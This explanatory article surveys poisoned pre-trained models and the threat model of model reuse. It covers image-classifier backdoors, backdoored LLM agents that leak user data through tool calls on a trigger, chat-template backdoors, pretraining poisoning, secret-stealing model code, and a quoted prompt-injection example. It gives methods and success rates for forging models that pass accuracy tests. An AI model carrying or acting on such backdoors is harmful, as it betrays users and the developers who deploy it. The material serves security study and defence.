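# Poisoned pre-trained models and the inputs that trigger them: the threat model of model reuse

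## The threat model and the terms it uses

A pre-trained model is a neural network that one party has trained and offers to others for reuse. Developers download such models, often from a model hub (a site such as Hugging Face, where anyone can publish them), and build their own systems on top. This practice, called model reuse, saves them most of the work of training, but it also means that part of the finished system comes from someone they may know nothing about. Since 2017, computer-security researchers have studied how a malicious publisher could exploit this. The publisher could release a network that does well on every ordinary test but carries a hidden malfunction, wait until other people have built it into their products, and then supply an input that triggers the malfunction. *A Tale of Evil Twins* (Pang, Ji and colleagues, 2019), which appeared at a computer-security conference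 in 2020, sets this out as a threat model in three steps.

A threat model is a description of what an adversary wants, knows and can access, and when they act. Researchers fix these points before they test an attack or a defence, because a system is only ever secure against particular adversaries. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks by similar criteria. Under this taxonomy, an attack through a reused model is an integrity violation, because the adversary wants the system to give a wrong output of their choosing, rather than to go offline or reveal private data. The adversary acts twice, once on the model and once on the inputs to the running system. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks, the best-known variety, are the only attacks in the literature that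 require control of both training data and test data.

### Networks, training and reuse

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, often millions. A network that classifies images takes an image as a list of pixel values and outputs a probability for each class it can choose from. Its answer is the class with the highest probability. The network computes these probabilities in layers. Each layer multiplies the results of the previous one by weights, adds numbers called biases, and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, usually written θ. Nobody can tell by looking at them what the network will do with a given input.

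Training is the search for good parameters. The trainer collects examples $x_i$ with their correct labels $y_i$ and chooses a loss function ℓ, which measures how far the network's prediction $F(x_i;\theta)$ lies from the correct label. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters a little at a time so as to bring the total loss down, aiming for

$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i} \ell\big(F(x_i;\theta),\, y_i\big).$$

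This formula does not require the labels to be correct. A procedure that can train a network to recognise a melanoma can also train it to classify a melanoma as harmless whenever a blue dot appears in the corner of the picture. After training, the parameters stay fixed and the network processes new inputs, a stage called inference.

Developers usually modify a model they reuse. Fine-tuning means training the model further on the developer's own data, so that a network trained on one task can do a related one. *Model-Reuse Attacks on Deep Learning Systems* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) divides the usual system into two parts. A feature extractor $f$ turns the input $x$ into a feature vector $v = f(x)$, a list of numbers that represent properties such as texture. A classifier $g$ turns that vector into a class, so the whole system computes $g(f(x))$. Developers download the extractor, which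 is the harder part to train well, and add their own classifier, which is often very small.

The developer can then tune the system in one of two ways. Partial-system tuning trains only $g$, so the finished product contains the downloaded parameters of $f$ exactly as the publisher released them. Full-system tuning trains both $f$ and $g$, which changes the publisher's parameters to some degree, so anything hidden in them has to survive that change.

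### The three steps

Pang and colleagues assume an adversary who forges a poisoned model at training time. The model misbehaves on inputs the adversary has chosen and behaves normally on the rest. A developer then adds it to their own system, the host system, either during development, when first picking the components, or during maintenance, when replacing a component with a newer version. Once the system is running, the adversary makes it malfunction by sending it an adversarial input, one crafted or altered to make the model misbehave.

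The most familiar instance is the backdoor, in which the poisoned model responds to any input that contains a trigger, such as a small watermark on an image. The threat model also allows the adversary to target only one particular image, and to change both the model and the input. Pang and colleagues believed they were the first to study this combination of changes systematically.

They give three reasons for calling the threat model realistic. Networks have become so complex and so expensive to train that reusing them is "not only tempting but also necessary". Reputable firms such as Google publish some pre-trained models, but untrusted third parties supply most of those on the market. Because deep learning is now used in security-critical settings, adversaries have a strong incentive to build poisoned models, lure people into reusing them and trigger them once they are in use. Anyone can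 check the claims about cost and supply against what developers do, but the claim about incentives needs evidence about attackers, which is harder to get.

The statement is imprecise about how much the adversary has to know. Pang and colleagues define their attack by the adversary's objectives and say that the formulation assumes nothing about capability or resources, such as access to training data. The earlier papers they build on were more specific.

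### Where the threat model came from

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, described two parties, a user who wants a network and a trainer who provides it. The user might send the trainer a network design and a training set and get back trained parameters, or might download a model from an online repository and adapt it to a new task. The user tests the model on held-back data and accepts it only if its accuracy reaches a set threshold. A malicious trainer must therefore produce a model that passes this test, on data the trainer has never seen, but goes wrong whenever the trigger appears. When training is outsourced, the trainer cannot change the architecture the user specified but may tamper with the training process in any other way. Vassilev and colleagues credit *BadNets* as the first backdoor poisoning attack. Two months later, Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017), in *Neural Trojans*,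 warned of a vendor who sells trained networks with malicious functions hidden inside.

In both papers the adversary is whoever trained the model. *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2017), first a technical report and then a conference paper in February 2018, dropped that requirement. Its attacker downloads a model that somebody else has published, alters it and republishes the altered copy. Publishers usually keep their training data private, so the attacker generates substitute data from the model itself. Liu and colleagues say the alteration takes minutes to hours, compared with weeks to months for the original training. In their example, an attacker alters a company's self-driving network so that the car makes a U-turn whenever it sees a special sign at the roadside. The original and the copy would differ only in their weights, so a person comparing the two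 would have very little evidence of the change.

Ji and colleagues assume a more limited attacker. Their adversary supplies only the feature extractor, and neither knows nor controls the classifier, the fine-tuning method or the data the developer uses. The adversary also cannot alter inputs, so the trigger is a specific picture or recording that reaches the system in the ordinary way, perhaps with some noise or blur added along the way. Their paper also describes the two routes of entry, development and maintenance, that reappear in the later statement.

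Pang and colleagues again allow the adversary to craft inputs as well as models. So the later attacker is not weaker in every respect, and a result obtained under one paper's assumptions may not hold under another's.

### A skin-lesion screening system

In one case that Ji and colleagues tested, a developer wants a program that sorts photographs of skin lesions into three groups: malignant, melanocytic (arising from pigment cells) and epidermal. The developer has 3,239 labelled images, which is not many for training a large network from scratch. So the developer downloads Inception.v3, an image-recognition network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs. The developer keeps the network's feature extractor and attaches a small classifier with three outputs, then uses four fifths of the lesion images for fine-tuning and the rest for testing.

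People have used this design. Ji and colleagues modelled it on a published screening system built on the same network. That system reached 72.1% accuracy in a study where two dermatologists scored about 66%. The version Ji and colleagues built reached 77.2% with an unpoisoned extractor.

Now suppose an adversary has tampered with the extractor. The adversary starts from the genuine Inception.v3 and has two photographs, one of a particular patient's malignant lesion and one of a lesion from the class the adversary wants the system to report, such as epidermal. The adversary changes a small share of the parameters until the extractor produces much the same features for both lesions, disturbing everything else as little as possible, and then publishes the modified extractor. The developer adopts it, either when first building the system or later as an apparent update, fine-tunes it and runs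 the usual tests. When the system later receives the patient's photograph, it reports an epidermal lesion, while other patients' results are unaffected.

With well-chosen settings, the attack worked on 98% of the targeted images, and the screening system's accuracy differed from the unpoisoned version's by 0.3%. Ji and colleagues attacked a system they had built themselves, so these figures describe what happens once a poisoned extractor is in place, not how likely it is to get there.

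The attack in this case is also difficult in practice, because the adversary needs the patient's photograph before forging the model, and the clinic must later submit that photograph or one very close to it. A backdoor would avoid this difficulty, since any lesion photograph bearing the trigger would work, but someone would have to add the trigger to the photograph. Pang and colleagues, who also studied skin lesions but used a different network and seven disease categories, let the adversary alter the photograph, which again requires access to it before it reaches the system.

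### The same attack on a language model with tools

Many developers now build on language models and connect them to software that acts on what the models write. *Kerkoporta* (2026), a paper on backdoors in coding agents, uses "tool" for a named function that the model can invoke and "tool call" for the structured text that invokes it. A model set up this way, as an agent, can search a database, open a web page or send a message, and a poisoned model can do these things for an attacker.

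*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that closely matches the three steps. The attacker poses as a model provider and releases a language model whose parameters tie a trigger to a malicious action. A developer downloads it, fine-tunes it on clean records of agents doing their jobs, and deploys it. Later the agent reads a web page or a tool's output that contains the trigger, and responds with a tool call that sends the user's private data to a server the attacker controls. In the paper's web experiments, the trigger was in a hidden element of the page, which the agent would read but the user would not see.

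For agents, the developer fine-tunes the model and adds a harness, the program that carries out the tool calls, rather than adding a classifier as with image models. The attacker does not need to know the fine-tuning data but must know something about the harness, because a call to a tool that does not exist has no effect. Boisvert and colleagues therefore assume an attacker who knows which actions the system accepts, and in *Kerkoporta* the malicious call must suit whichever harness the victim runs.

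Delivering the trigger, on the other hand, looks easier, because the attacker only has to get it into something the agent will read, not into the system's own input channel. Delivery may be easier still if the trigger is a string that turns up in normal work, and *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that ordinary-looking file paths can work as triggers. However, the attacker in that paper starts by slipping poisoned text into an honest developer's training data, and never publishes a model.

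Standard catalogues of attacks now include the reuse version of this threat. Vassilev and colleagues list maliciously designed pre-trained models among the supply-chain attacks on generative AI, and *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that backdoored agent models can spread through model hubs.

### What has to be true for the attack to work

The threat model rests on the same six assumptions for lesion photographs and tool calls. A real attack succeeds only if all six hold. For example, an adversary who can build a perfect poisoned model still fails if nobody installs it.

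1. The model can be forged. Somebody can make a network misbehave on chosen inputs and behave normally otherwise, without seeing the developer's data or knowing what the developer will build around it.
2. The inputs can be delivered. The patient's photograph, or the web page with the trigger, reaches the running system in a form the poisoned model still responds to.
3. The model gets in. A developer picks the poisoned model over the honest alternatives, or accepts it as an update.
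4. The poisoning survives. Fine-tuning does not erase it, and neither does compression, the shrinking of a network so that it runs more cheaply.
5. It goes unnoticed. The developer's accuracy tests come out normal, and no inspection of the model or its inputs gives it away.
6. Someone has a motive. There is a person or group for whom one false diagnosis, or one batch of stolen data, is worth the trouble of forging a model and waiting for a stranger to use it, when simpler attacks may be available.

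## What counts as a poisoned model

Before anyone can test whether a model is poisoned, they have to specify which inputs the adversary is targeting and how far the model may stray on the rest. Pang and colleagues do this with an optimisation problem. The adversary starts from a genuine model with parameters $\theta_\circ$ and looks for new parameters $\tilde\theta$ such that

$$\tilde\theta = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\in\mathcal{T}}\big[\ell(F(x;\theta),\,t_x)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{x\in\mathcal{R}}\big[\,|F(x;\theta)-F(x;\theta_\circ)|\,\big]\le\delta.$$

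The expression to minimise is the one from ordinary training, with the adversary's labels in place of the correct ones. $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of target inputs, $t_x$ is the output the adversary wants for input $x$, $\ell$ is the usual loss function, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average. In the skin-lesion system, $\mathcal{T}$ contains one patient's photograph, perhaps with a few blurred copies, and $t_x$ is "epidermal". The loss is low when the system assigns that answer a high probability.

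The condition after "subject to" limits the side effects. $\mathcal{R}$ is a reference set, a sample of inputs that are not targets, such as other patients' lesions. The adversary compares the predictions of the genuine and the altered model on these inputs, and the average difference must not exceed the bound $\delta$. If a disagreement about the class counts as 1 and an agreement as 0, $\delta = 0.01$ allows the two models to disagree on one reference image in a hundred. The developer in the skin-lesion case keeps about 650 images for testing, so a 1% rate there would mean six or seven changed predictions. Ji and colleagues point out that two training runs on the same data also produce slightly different models without any tampering, so a developer could easily attribute a small difference to chance.

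The same equation covers backdoors, where $\mathcal{T}$ contains many different images, all stamped with the trigger, and $t_x$ is usually the same class for every image.

The bound compares the poisoned model with the genuine one and doesn't use the correct answers. This makes it stricter than the acceptance test in *BadNets*, where the user only checks that accuracy is high enough. Two networks that are each 90% accurate can disagree on as many as a fifth of all images, if they get different ones wrong. But the bound is only an average over a sample, so a model can meet it and still do much worse on one kind of image. In one of the poisoned traffic-sign networks that Gu and colleagues built, accuracy on clean images fell from 90.0% to 87.1% overall, while accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%.

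The equation defines the adversary's goal, but an adversary often cannot solve it directly, so methods for forging a model approximate it with whatever data is available. In the skin-lesion case, the adversary cannot calculate the loss without the developer's classifier and has no collection of lesion images to use as $\mathcal{R}$. Ji and colleagues therefore match the features of two photographs instead.

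### How to forge one

An adversary who controls the training can pollute the training data. Gu and colleagues took some of the training images, added copies with the trigger and a false label, and retrained the network, adjusting a few training settings where necessary. They first attacked a network that classified handwritten digits with 99.5% accuracy. The trigger was a single bright pixel in the corner, and they tried all 90 ways of mislabeling one digit as another. The error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17%, and at least 99.91% of triggered images received the false label. The attack still succeeded when triggered images made up only 10% of the training set.

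Gu and colleagues next backdoored a detector for US traffic signs trained on 8,612 images. The trigger was a sticker the size of a Post-it note showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, and it was meant to make the network classify stop signs as speed-limit signs. Depending on the sticker, this worked for 90.3% to 94.2% of stop signs. The backdoored networks' average accuracy on clean images was between 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. Gu and colleagues also put a yellow Post-it on a real stop sign near their office, and the network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

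This method requires a training set and enough computing power to train on it, but the adversary can choose almost any trigger. The false labels do not have to be obvious. Pang and colleagues mention a variant in which the poisoned images look to a person like ordinary members of the desired class and resemble the target only in the features the network computes.

The attacker in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* has a finished network but no training data. Liu and colleagues worked backwards from each of the network's outputs to an artificial image that produced that output with high confidence. Most of these images look nothing like the people or objects they stand for, but they work well enough for retraining. Liu and colleagues then retrained the network's later layers on pairs of images, one without the trigger and correctly labelled, the other with the trigger and the false label.

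Without the original training data, the attacker has less choice over the trigger. When Liu and colleagues tried an arbitrary logo, it hardly worked, because it affected most of the network's internal units weakly and evenly. Amplifying that effect would have disrupted the network's normal behaviour. They therefore fixed only the trigger's outline and calculated the pixels inside it to strongly activate a few chosen units. They attacked five networks, which recognised faces, speech, ages and the attitude of a sentence, and drove a car. On average, the networks produced the attacker's chosen output for 96.58% of triggered inputs drawn from the original data and 97.15% of those drawn from other data. The attack added 2.35% to their errors on ordinary test data.

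An adversary can also change selected parameters directly instead of retraining the model. Gu and colleagues had already allowed their malicious trainer to set parameters by hand, and Ji and colleagues based their attack on this idea. They estimate how changing each parameter would affect the features of both photographs, then change only the parameters that move the target's features far in the desired direction while disturbing the other's little. A general backdoor takes more than two photographs, but *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports success rates of at least 96%, with less than 3% lost accuracy, using only 50 to 250 samples and no access to the training data.

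The assumption that somebody can forge the model is therefore well supported for image networks. The researchers attacked well-known networks with little data. Their results are less informative about how a forged model performs after a stranger has adapted it.

The definition carries over to language models with small changes. The desired output $t_x$ becomes a piece of text or a kind of behaviour, and the reference check has to cover whatever the model does when the trigger is absent. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier attacks at several stages of training. One from 2023 used as few as 100 poisoned examples of instructions and answers to make a model treat arbitrary phrases as negative. Another that year poisoned the human preference ratings that developers use to refine a model's answers.

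In their fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. They measured how often the trigger worked and how often the model behaved normally without it. They also tested phrases that resembled the trigger, which is useful because a random reference set would almost never contain them. The model behaved normally on these too. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had very little effect. Anyone who can fine-tune an open model can mix in such examples, so making a poisoned language model does not require the resources to train one from scratch.

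### Why a network can do both

The simplest backdoored system would have one network for the normal task, another to detect the trigger, and a final step that selects which output to use. Gu and colleagues use this design to explain why backdoors should be possible, but their malicious trainer cannot add parts to the architecture the user asked for, so the extra behaviour has to fit into the existing parameters. In their poisoned digit network, they found filters (small pattern detectors) in the first layer that appeared to be dedicated to the trigger. In the traffic-sign networks, they found groups of units in a later layer that became active only when the sticker was present.

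Ji and colleagues explain this by the capacity of large networks, meaning the range of functions their parameters can represent. Earlier research showed that many networks have enough capacity to memorise their entire training sets. Such a network can also memorise a single photograph with a false label. In effect, the adversary shifts the boundary between two classes near that photograph and leaves it almost unchanged elsewhere.

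Ji and colleagues tested how the size of the feature extractor affects the attack on a face-verification system. They compared the original extractor with two smaller versions, made by removing a quarter or half of the filters and retraining the rest, for compression ratios of 0.75 and 0.5. As the ratio rose from 0.5 to 1, with the other settings fixed, the attack success rate grew by 28% and the system's accuracy by 13.3%. They do not say whether these are percentage points or relative increases.

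The result fits the capacity explanation but is weak evidence for it. It covers three sizes of one network, and removing half the filters also made the system worse at its ordinary task. That general damage may have weakened the attack, rather than a lack of room to memorise things. Ji and colleagues say only that capacity "may partially explain" the attack. They also conclude that a developer who shrinks the network to leave less room for an attack is likely to lose accuracy as well, which holds under either explanation.

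Memorisation also explains the attack on a single photograph better than it explains a backdoor. A backdoored network has to respond to the trigger on images it has never processed, so it must have learned a general rule. The dedicated filters and units suggest that it learned to detect the trigger much as it learned to detect edges or colours.

### Four things that resemble a poisoned model

Sometimes the developer is honest and a third party plants the bad data. Language models first learn from huge collections of text, a stage called pretraining. Much of this text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish. They measured success by perplexity,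 a score for how unpredictable a text is, which rises sharply when a model writes nonsense. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the trigger produced gibberish at every model size. It raised perplexity by more than 200, and a rise of 50 already meant noticeably degraded text.

For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needed a fixed percentage, which would make large models much harder to poison. However, gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a separate experiment with a trigger that switched the output from English to German, continued training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

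A model that has picked up a backdoor in this way satisfies the equation just as a deliberately forged one does, so it counts as poisoned, but its publisher is also a victim. The attacker could not choose its parameters, test it before release or stop the developer from filtering the data. Downloading only from trustworthy publishers is a sensible precaution against forgers, but an honest publisher may pass on a backdoor without knowing it.

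The definition excludes malicious code in model files. Some file formats allow code to run when a person loads a model, and the security scanners on the big model hubs concentrate on this danger, as Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*. Such code attacks the computer that opens the file, whatever the network would have predicted, so there are no target inputs. The definition also excludes models whose parameters are changed only to hide data, because no chosen input makes the network misbehave. Fogel and colleagues cite work that stored malware in the least significant bits of a model's weights while preserving what the model does.

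Fogel and colleagues' own attack comes closer. A chat model takes conversations in a particular format, and a small program called a chat template converts the user's messages into that format. In GGUF, a popular file format for compressed language models, the template is stored in the same file as the weights. The attacker downloads a legitimate file, adds a few lines to the template and republishes it. When a user's message contains the trigger phrase, the template inserts a hidden instruction ahead of the conversation. Otherwise, the template works as before.

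Fogel and colleagues tried this on eighteen models from seven families. On average, the trigger cut the accuracy of factual answers from 90% to 15%. In other tests, it made models include web addresses chosen by the attacker more than 80% of the time. They measured no loss of quality when the trigger was absent. The altered files passed Hugging Face's automated security scans. The potential reach is large, since the site hosted more than 1.8 million GGUF files in April 2026.

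The weights in such a file are clean, so $\theta = \theta_\circ$ and the network is not poisoned. If $F$ stood for everything in the file, including the template, the file would meet the definition. Treating the weights and the template separately makes sense because the remedies differ. A template is readable text, which a developer can compare with the original or replace. Fine-tuning the weights does not remove an instruction hidden in the template.

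Finally, a model may just be faulty. Suppose most of an honest developer's photographs of harmless lesions happened to show a blue marker at the edge. The network might learn that a blue marker means "harmless" and then misclassify any melanoma photographed beside one. This looks exactly like a backdoor with a blue trigger, except that nobody planned it. The equation includes an adversary's choice of $\mathcal{T}$ and $t_x$, which nobody can determine from the parameters.

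Comparing a suspect network with an unpoisoned one can at least show whether its weakness is unusual. When Gu and colleagues put their yellow square on signs, an unpoisoned network's average accuracy fell from 90.0% to 82.0%, while a network they had poisoned to give random wrong answers was 1.3% accurate. Because unpoisoned networks also make errors on marked signs, a few such errors would be very weak evidence of poisoning.

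### Hard cases

An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that a developer adds to a large model to change its style or teach it a new task, leaving the base model's own parameters unchanged. An adapter is not a complete network, so it cannot be a poisoned model by itself. But the base model and the adapter produce predictions together, and if the combination misbehaves on chosen inputs, it is poisoned, even if the base model came from a reliable source. Choosing the genuine model for comparison is difficult. Adapters are meant to change the model's behavior, so a difference from the base model is weak evidence of poisoning. The right comparison would be with the base model plus an unpoisoned adapter for the same task, but such an adapter may not exist.

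**A merge of two models.** Developers can combine two networks of the same architecture, for instance by averaging their parameters. The definition applies to the resulting network, whatever models went into it. If one of the originals had a backdoor, averaging may preserve it or weaken it until the trigger no longer works, and only testing the merged model can show which. Conceivably, an adversary could also publish a model that passes every test alone and misbehaves only after somebody merges it with another. Neither original would then satisfy the equation, and the developer who merged them would have created the poisoned model without knowing it.

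**A model without its safety training.** Fairly light fine-tuning can weaken or remove a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, and Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* that "uncensored" variants circulate in underground communities. Such a model is not poisoned if its publisher openly announces the change. It complies with harmful requests in general, rather than behaving normally except on a small set of targets, so anyone who tries a few will notice. By contrast, the Llama model that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned refused such requests until the trigger appeared. An openly modified model could still contain a hidden backdoor, and the announcement may even help to conceal it, since users already expect the model to differ from the original.

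**A poisoned model can steal fine-tuning data.** A developer fine-tunes a downloaded model on private records and then offers the finished system to the public. The attacker sends it certain queries and gets some of the records back. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attacks through the model's code from earlier ones through its weights. In the earlier attacks, the attacker trained the model before release to memorise whatever followed a certain opening phrase. Li and colleagues argue that this works for ordinary prose but fails for passwords and access keys, which look random and rarely follow a predictable phrase.

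Li and colleagues' attack uses the code that defines the network. Many publishers supply this code with the weights, and nearly half of the 60 leading text-generation models they surveyed on Hugging Face require users to run it. During fine-tuning, the malicious code picks out likely secrets and adds training examples that link each one to a query the attacker can reconstruct later. In the default set-up, training an adapter for a small Llama model, the attack recovered over 98% of the secrets character for character.

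The downloaded weights can be entirely clean in this attack, so at that stage it is a case of malicious code. After fine-tuning, the model returns secrets in response to the attacker's queries and otherwise behaves almost normally, so the developer's own training run has produced a poisoned model. The older attack through the weights fits the definition less well. The released model contains no private records yet, and the attacker has altered how it will learn from data it has not received. The equation, however, compares predictions at a single moment and requires the adversary to specify the desired output $t_x$ in advance, which a thief cannot do because that output is a secret they do not yet know.

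## What the adversary does at inference time

In the threat model of Pang and colleagues, the adversary crafts the input that sets off the poisoned model, using a method from earlier research on honest networks. The adversary takes a genuine input $x_\circ$, picks the class $t$ that the network should report, and searches close to $x_\circ$ for an input that produces it:

$$\tilde x = \arg\min_{x}\; \ell\big(F(x;\theta_\circ),\,t\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert x-x_\circ\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon.$$

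The condition limits the largest change to any single pixel value, which is the expression on its left. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, $\epsilon = 0.03$ lets each value rise or fall by at most 3% of the full range, which is hard to see in a photograph. Pang and colleagues use "fidelity" to mean how closely the altered input resembles the original.

Like training, the search lowers a loss, but it adjusts the input instead of the parameters. In the simplest method, the adversary computes whether raising each pixel value would raise or lower the loss, then moves each value by $\epsilon$ in the direction that lowers it. Pang and colleagues use projected gradient descent, which takes many smaller steps and moves any value that passes the limit back within it.

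The search uses the genuine parameters $\theta_\circ$, so it works on a network nobody has tampered with. It succeeds partly because an image contains so many values. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. If the permitted change to each value lowers the loss by only 0.00001, all the changes together lower it by about 1.5. With the usual loss for classifiers, that makes the adversary's class about four and a half times as probable. Random noise of the same strength does much less, because some of its changes raise the loss and others lower it.

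Gu and colleagues regard adversarial inputs as bugs in non-malicious models. One reason to poison a model instead of exploiting these bugs is that the adversary can choose the trigger. Other researchers had already fooled an unpoisoned network with stickers on a stop sign, but they had to use patterns that happened to confuse it. With a backdoor, the adversary can choose a less noticeable sticker. Gu and colleagues also expected backdoors to remain a threat even if someone found a way to prevent adversarial inputs. Backdoors rely on a network's ability to recognise a property of an input and treat inputs with that property differently. Networks need this ability to function, so a defence could not simply remove it.

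### One trigger for every input

The search above produces a change for one image, and the adversary has to repeat it for the next. A trigger works on all of them. Pang and colleagues treat it as a single change $r$, which the adversary adds to every image, and choose the trigger and the model's parameters together:

$$\min_{r,\,\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\in\mathcal{T}}\big[\ell(F(x+r;\theta),\,t)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert r\rVert\le\epsilon \;\text{ and }\; \mathbb{E}_{x\in\mathcal{R}}\big[\,|F(x;\theta)-F(x;\theta_\circ)|\,\big]\le\delta.$$

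Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of images before the adversary adds the trigger. The first condition keeps the trigger small, and the second limits side effects, as in the definition of a poisoned model.

Unpoisoned networks can also have universal triggers. Gu and colleagues cite research that found single perturbations able to fool a network on many different images, and even to fool networks of different designs. Poisoning lets the adversary choose what the trigger looks like and make the network respond to it more reliably.

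Most backdoor attacks choose the trigger and the poisoned model one after the other. Liu and colleagues, for example, finished their trigger before they retrained the network. Pang and colleagues argue that this produces a worse trigger, a worse model or both, and that the adversary does better by optimizing the two together.

The equation suits a faint watermark better than a real sticker. A sticker covers whatever lies beneath it, so the change in pixel values differs from one image to the next. It also changes a few pixels by a large amount, so a limit on the largest change to any pixel would rule it out. It makes more sense to measure a sticker by its size or transparency. For language models, "adding" a trigger can only mean inserting words into the text.

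### Three grades of access to inputs

The papers behind this threat model differ widely in how much control they give the adversary over the running system's inputs. Ji and colleagues allow "no influence over inputs", so their adversary can only wait for the chosen photograph or recording to arrive. To make the model tolerate noise, they also build it around altered copies of that input. They identify the parts that matter most for the input's classification, keep those and randomly alter the rest.

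How long this adversary has to wait depends on the application. For the skin-lesion system, the adversary must wait until somebody submits a particular patient's photograph. For face recognition, the chosen input can be the adversary's own face, so the adversary only has to walk up to the camera. Deciding when to appear gives the adversary some influence over the inputs, even without editing the image. Ji and colleagues report a 97% success rate for making a face-recognition system identify a given face as a particular other person.

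In a backdoor attack, the adversary must be able to add the trigger by editing the file or placing an object in the scene. Pang and colleagues go further and let the adversary compute a separate change for every input. That adversary must obtain each input before the system does, compute the change and pass on the altered version with its fine detail intact. This is easy for someone uploading their own pictures to a website, but someone targeting a hospital's camera would first have to break into the hospital's computers.

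An adversary who waits and an adversary who crafts inputs belong to different threat models, though papers often cite them together. Pang and colleagues cite Ji and colleagues on how a poisoned model enters a system. But Ji and colleagues ruled out an adversary who crafts inputs, and gave this as one reason their attack was more realistic than a backdoor. The 98% success rate in the skin-lesion case is therefore evidence about an adversary who waits. It doesn't show how much of a calculated change to an input would remain when the input reaches the network.

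Work on agents also groups different kinds of trigger together. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on agentic systems, notes that a backdoored component can stay dormant until a particular prompt, context or stage of tool use activates it. Someone has to write the prompt, but the agent may reach the stage of tool use without any help from the adversary.

### What survives the camera

Experiments that stamp a trigger onto a digital image assume that the adversary can alter the image after the camera has produced it. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) criticises this as a strong assumption and instead uses everyday objects as triggers, which the attacker wears or holds in front of a face-recognition system. The attacks worked, but the position of the object was critical. The networks relied most on the centre of the face, so objects near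 its edge were less effective.

Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) found in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* that a backdoor attack becomes far less effective when the trigger's appearance or location differs between training and testing, as happens when somebody photographs a real object from a new angle. Most backdoor experiments keep both the same.

*BadVLA* (2025) reports the opposite for vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements for a robot. The trigger's position made almost no difference, and a physical object such as a red mug worked as a trigger. The studies' systems and training methods differ too much to say which result is typical. An adversary who controls training can at least prepare for variation in the trigger's position by showing the network the trigger in many places.

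Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested an attack on robots in more detail in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*. The attack was meant to make a robot pick up an added object and put it on a plate whenever that object was on the table, whatever the instruction said. In simulation, it succeeded in 80.3% of trials on average against a model called π0.5. They then ran a poisoned version of the same model on a real robot arm, with a blue cup as the trigger and four tasks, such as putting a toy apple in a bowl. For each task, they had trained the model on 200 clean demonstrations and two poisoned ones. With the cup present, the robot completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 trials, or 57.5%.

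The drop may have more to do with the robot's clumsy arm than with the model failing to recognise the trigger through the camera. The attack was about as reliable as the robot's ordinary tasks, of which the poisoned robot completed only 60% when the cup was absent and an unpoisoned version completed 62.5%.

Huang and colleagues tested image processing separately, in simulation and on another model. JPEG compression, which discards fine detail to make image files smaller, cut the attack's success rate from 86.4% to 75.2%, and a light blur cut it to 72.6%. Ordinary task success also fell, from 95.2% to 92.4% with compression and 91.0% with blur, so some of the attack's decline came from the robot seeing its work less clearly. Unlike the changes in the first equation, a solid object doesn't depend on exact pixel values, which makes it a robust trigger. The same processing should weaken those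 changes more.

Not every object works equally well as a trigger. In simulation, Huang and colleagues calculated the trigger's surface pattern, size and position to suit the model, which raised the success rate from 20.4% to 86.4%. However, they limited themselves to poisoning 1% of the demonstrations, a limit that does not apply to an adversary who trains and publishes the whole model.

### Phrases, pages and dates

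Text can't blur the way an image can, so a trigger phrase reaches the model exactly as written. The difficulty is getting it into the right conversation. An adversary who types the phrase into a public chatbot makes it misbehave only in their own conversation, which is enough if they want it to answer a question it would normally refuse. To harm another user, the adversary needs the phrase to appear in that user's conversation, either because the user happens to type it or because the system reads text that contains it.

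Delivering the trigger is easier when the target is an agent that reads web pages, but Boisvert and colleagues found that the trigger's wording matters. They compared text resembling the labels that web pages provide for screen readers with a random-looking string of identifiers, both 100 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). With 5% of the training examples poisoned, the natural text set off the attack in 98.2% of tasks and the random string in only 8.4%. Raising the share to 25% brought the random string up to 59.0%, but the agent's ordinary performance dropped sharply. The model learns natural text more easily, but an innocent page might contain that text by chance, which would hardly ever happen with a random string.

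An adversary who can put text in front of an agent could skip the poisoning and write an instruction such as "send the user's details to this address". This is called prompt injection, and it works on models that have not been poisoned. Boisvert and colleagues tested the same injected text on models before and after training on poisoned data. The poisoning raised the text's success rate from 17% to 100% of tasks on a customer-service benchmark and from 41% to about 92% on a web-browsing benchmark. However, they used one fixed text and fairly small models, and an attacker who kept rewriting the instruction might achieve part of this gain without poisoning. The poisoned data also came from a compromised environment rather than from a malicious publisher.

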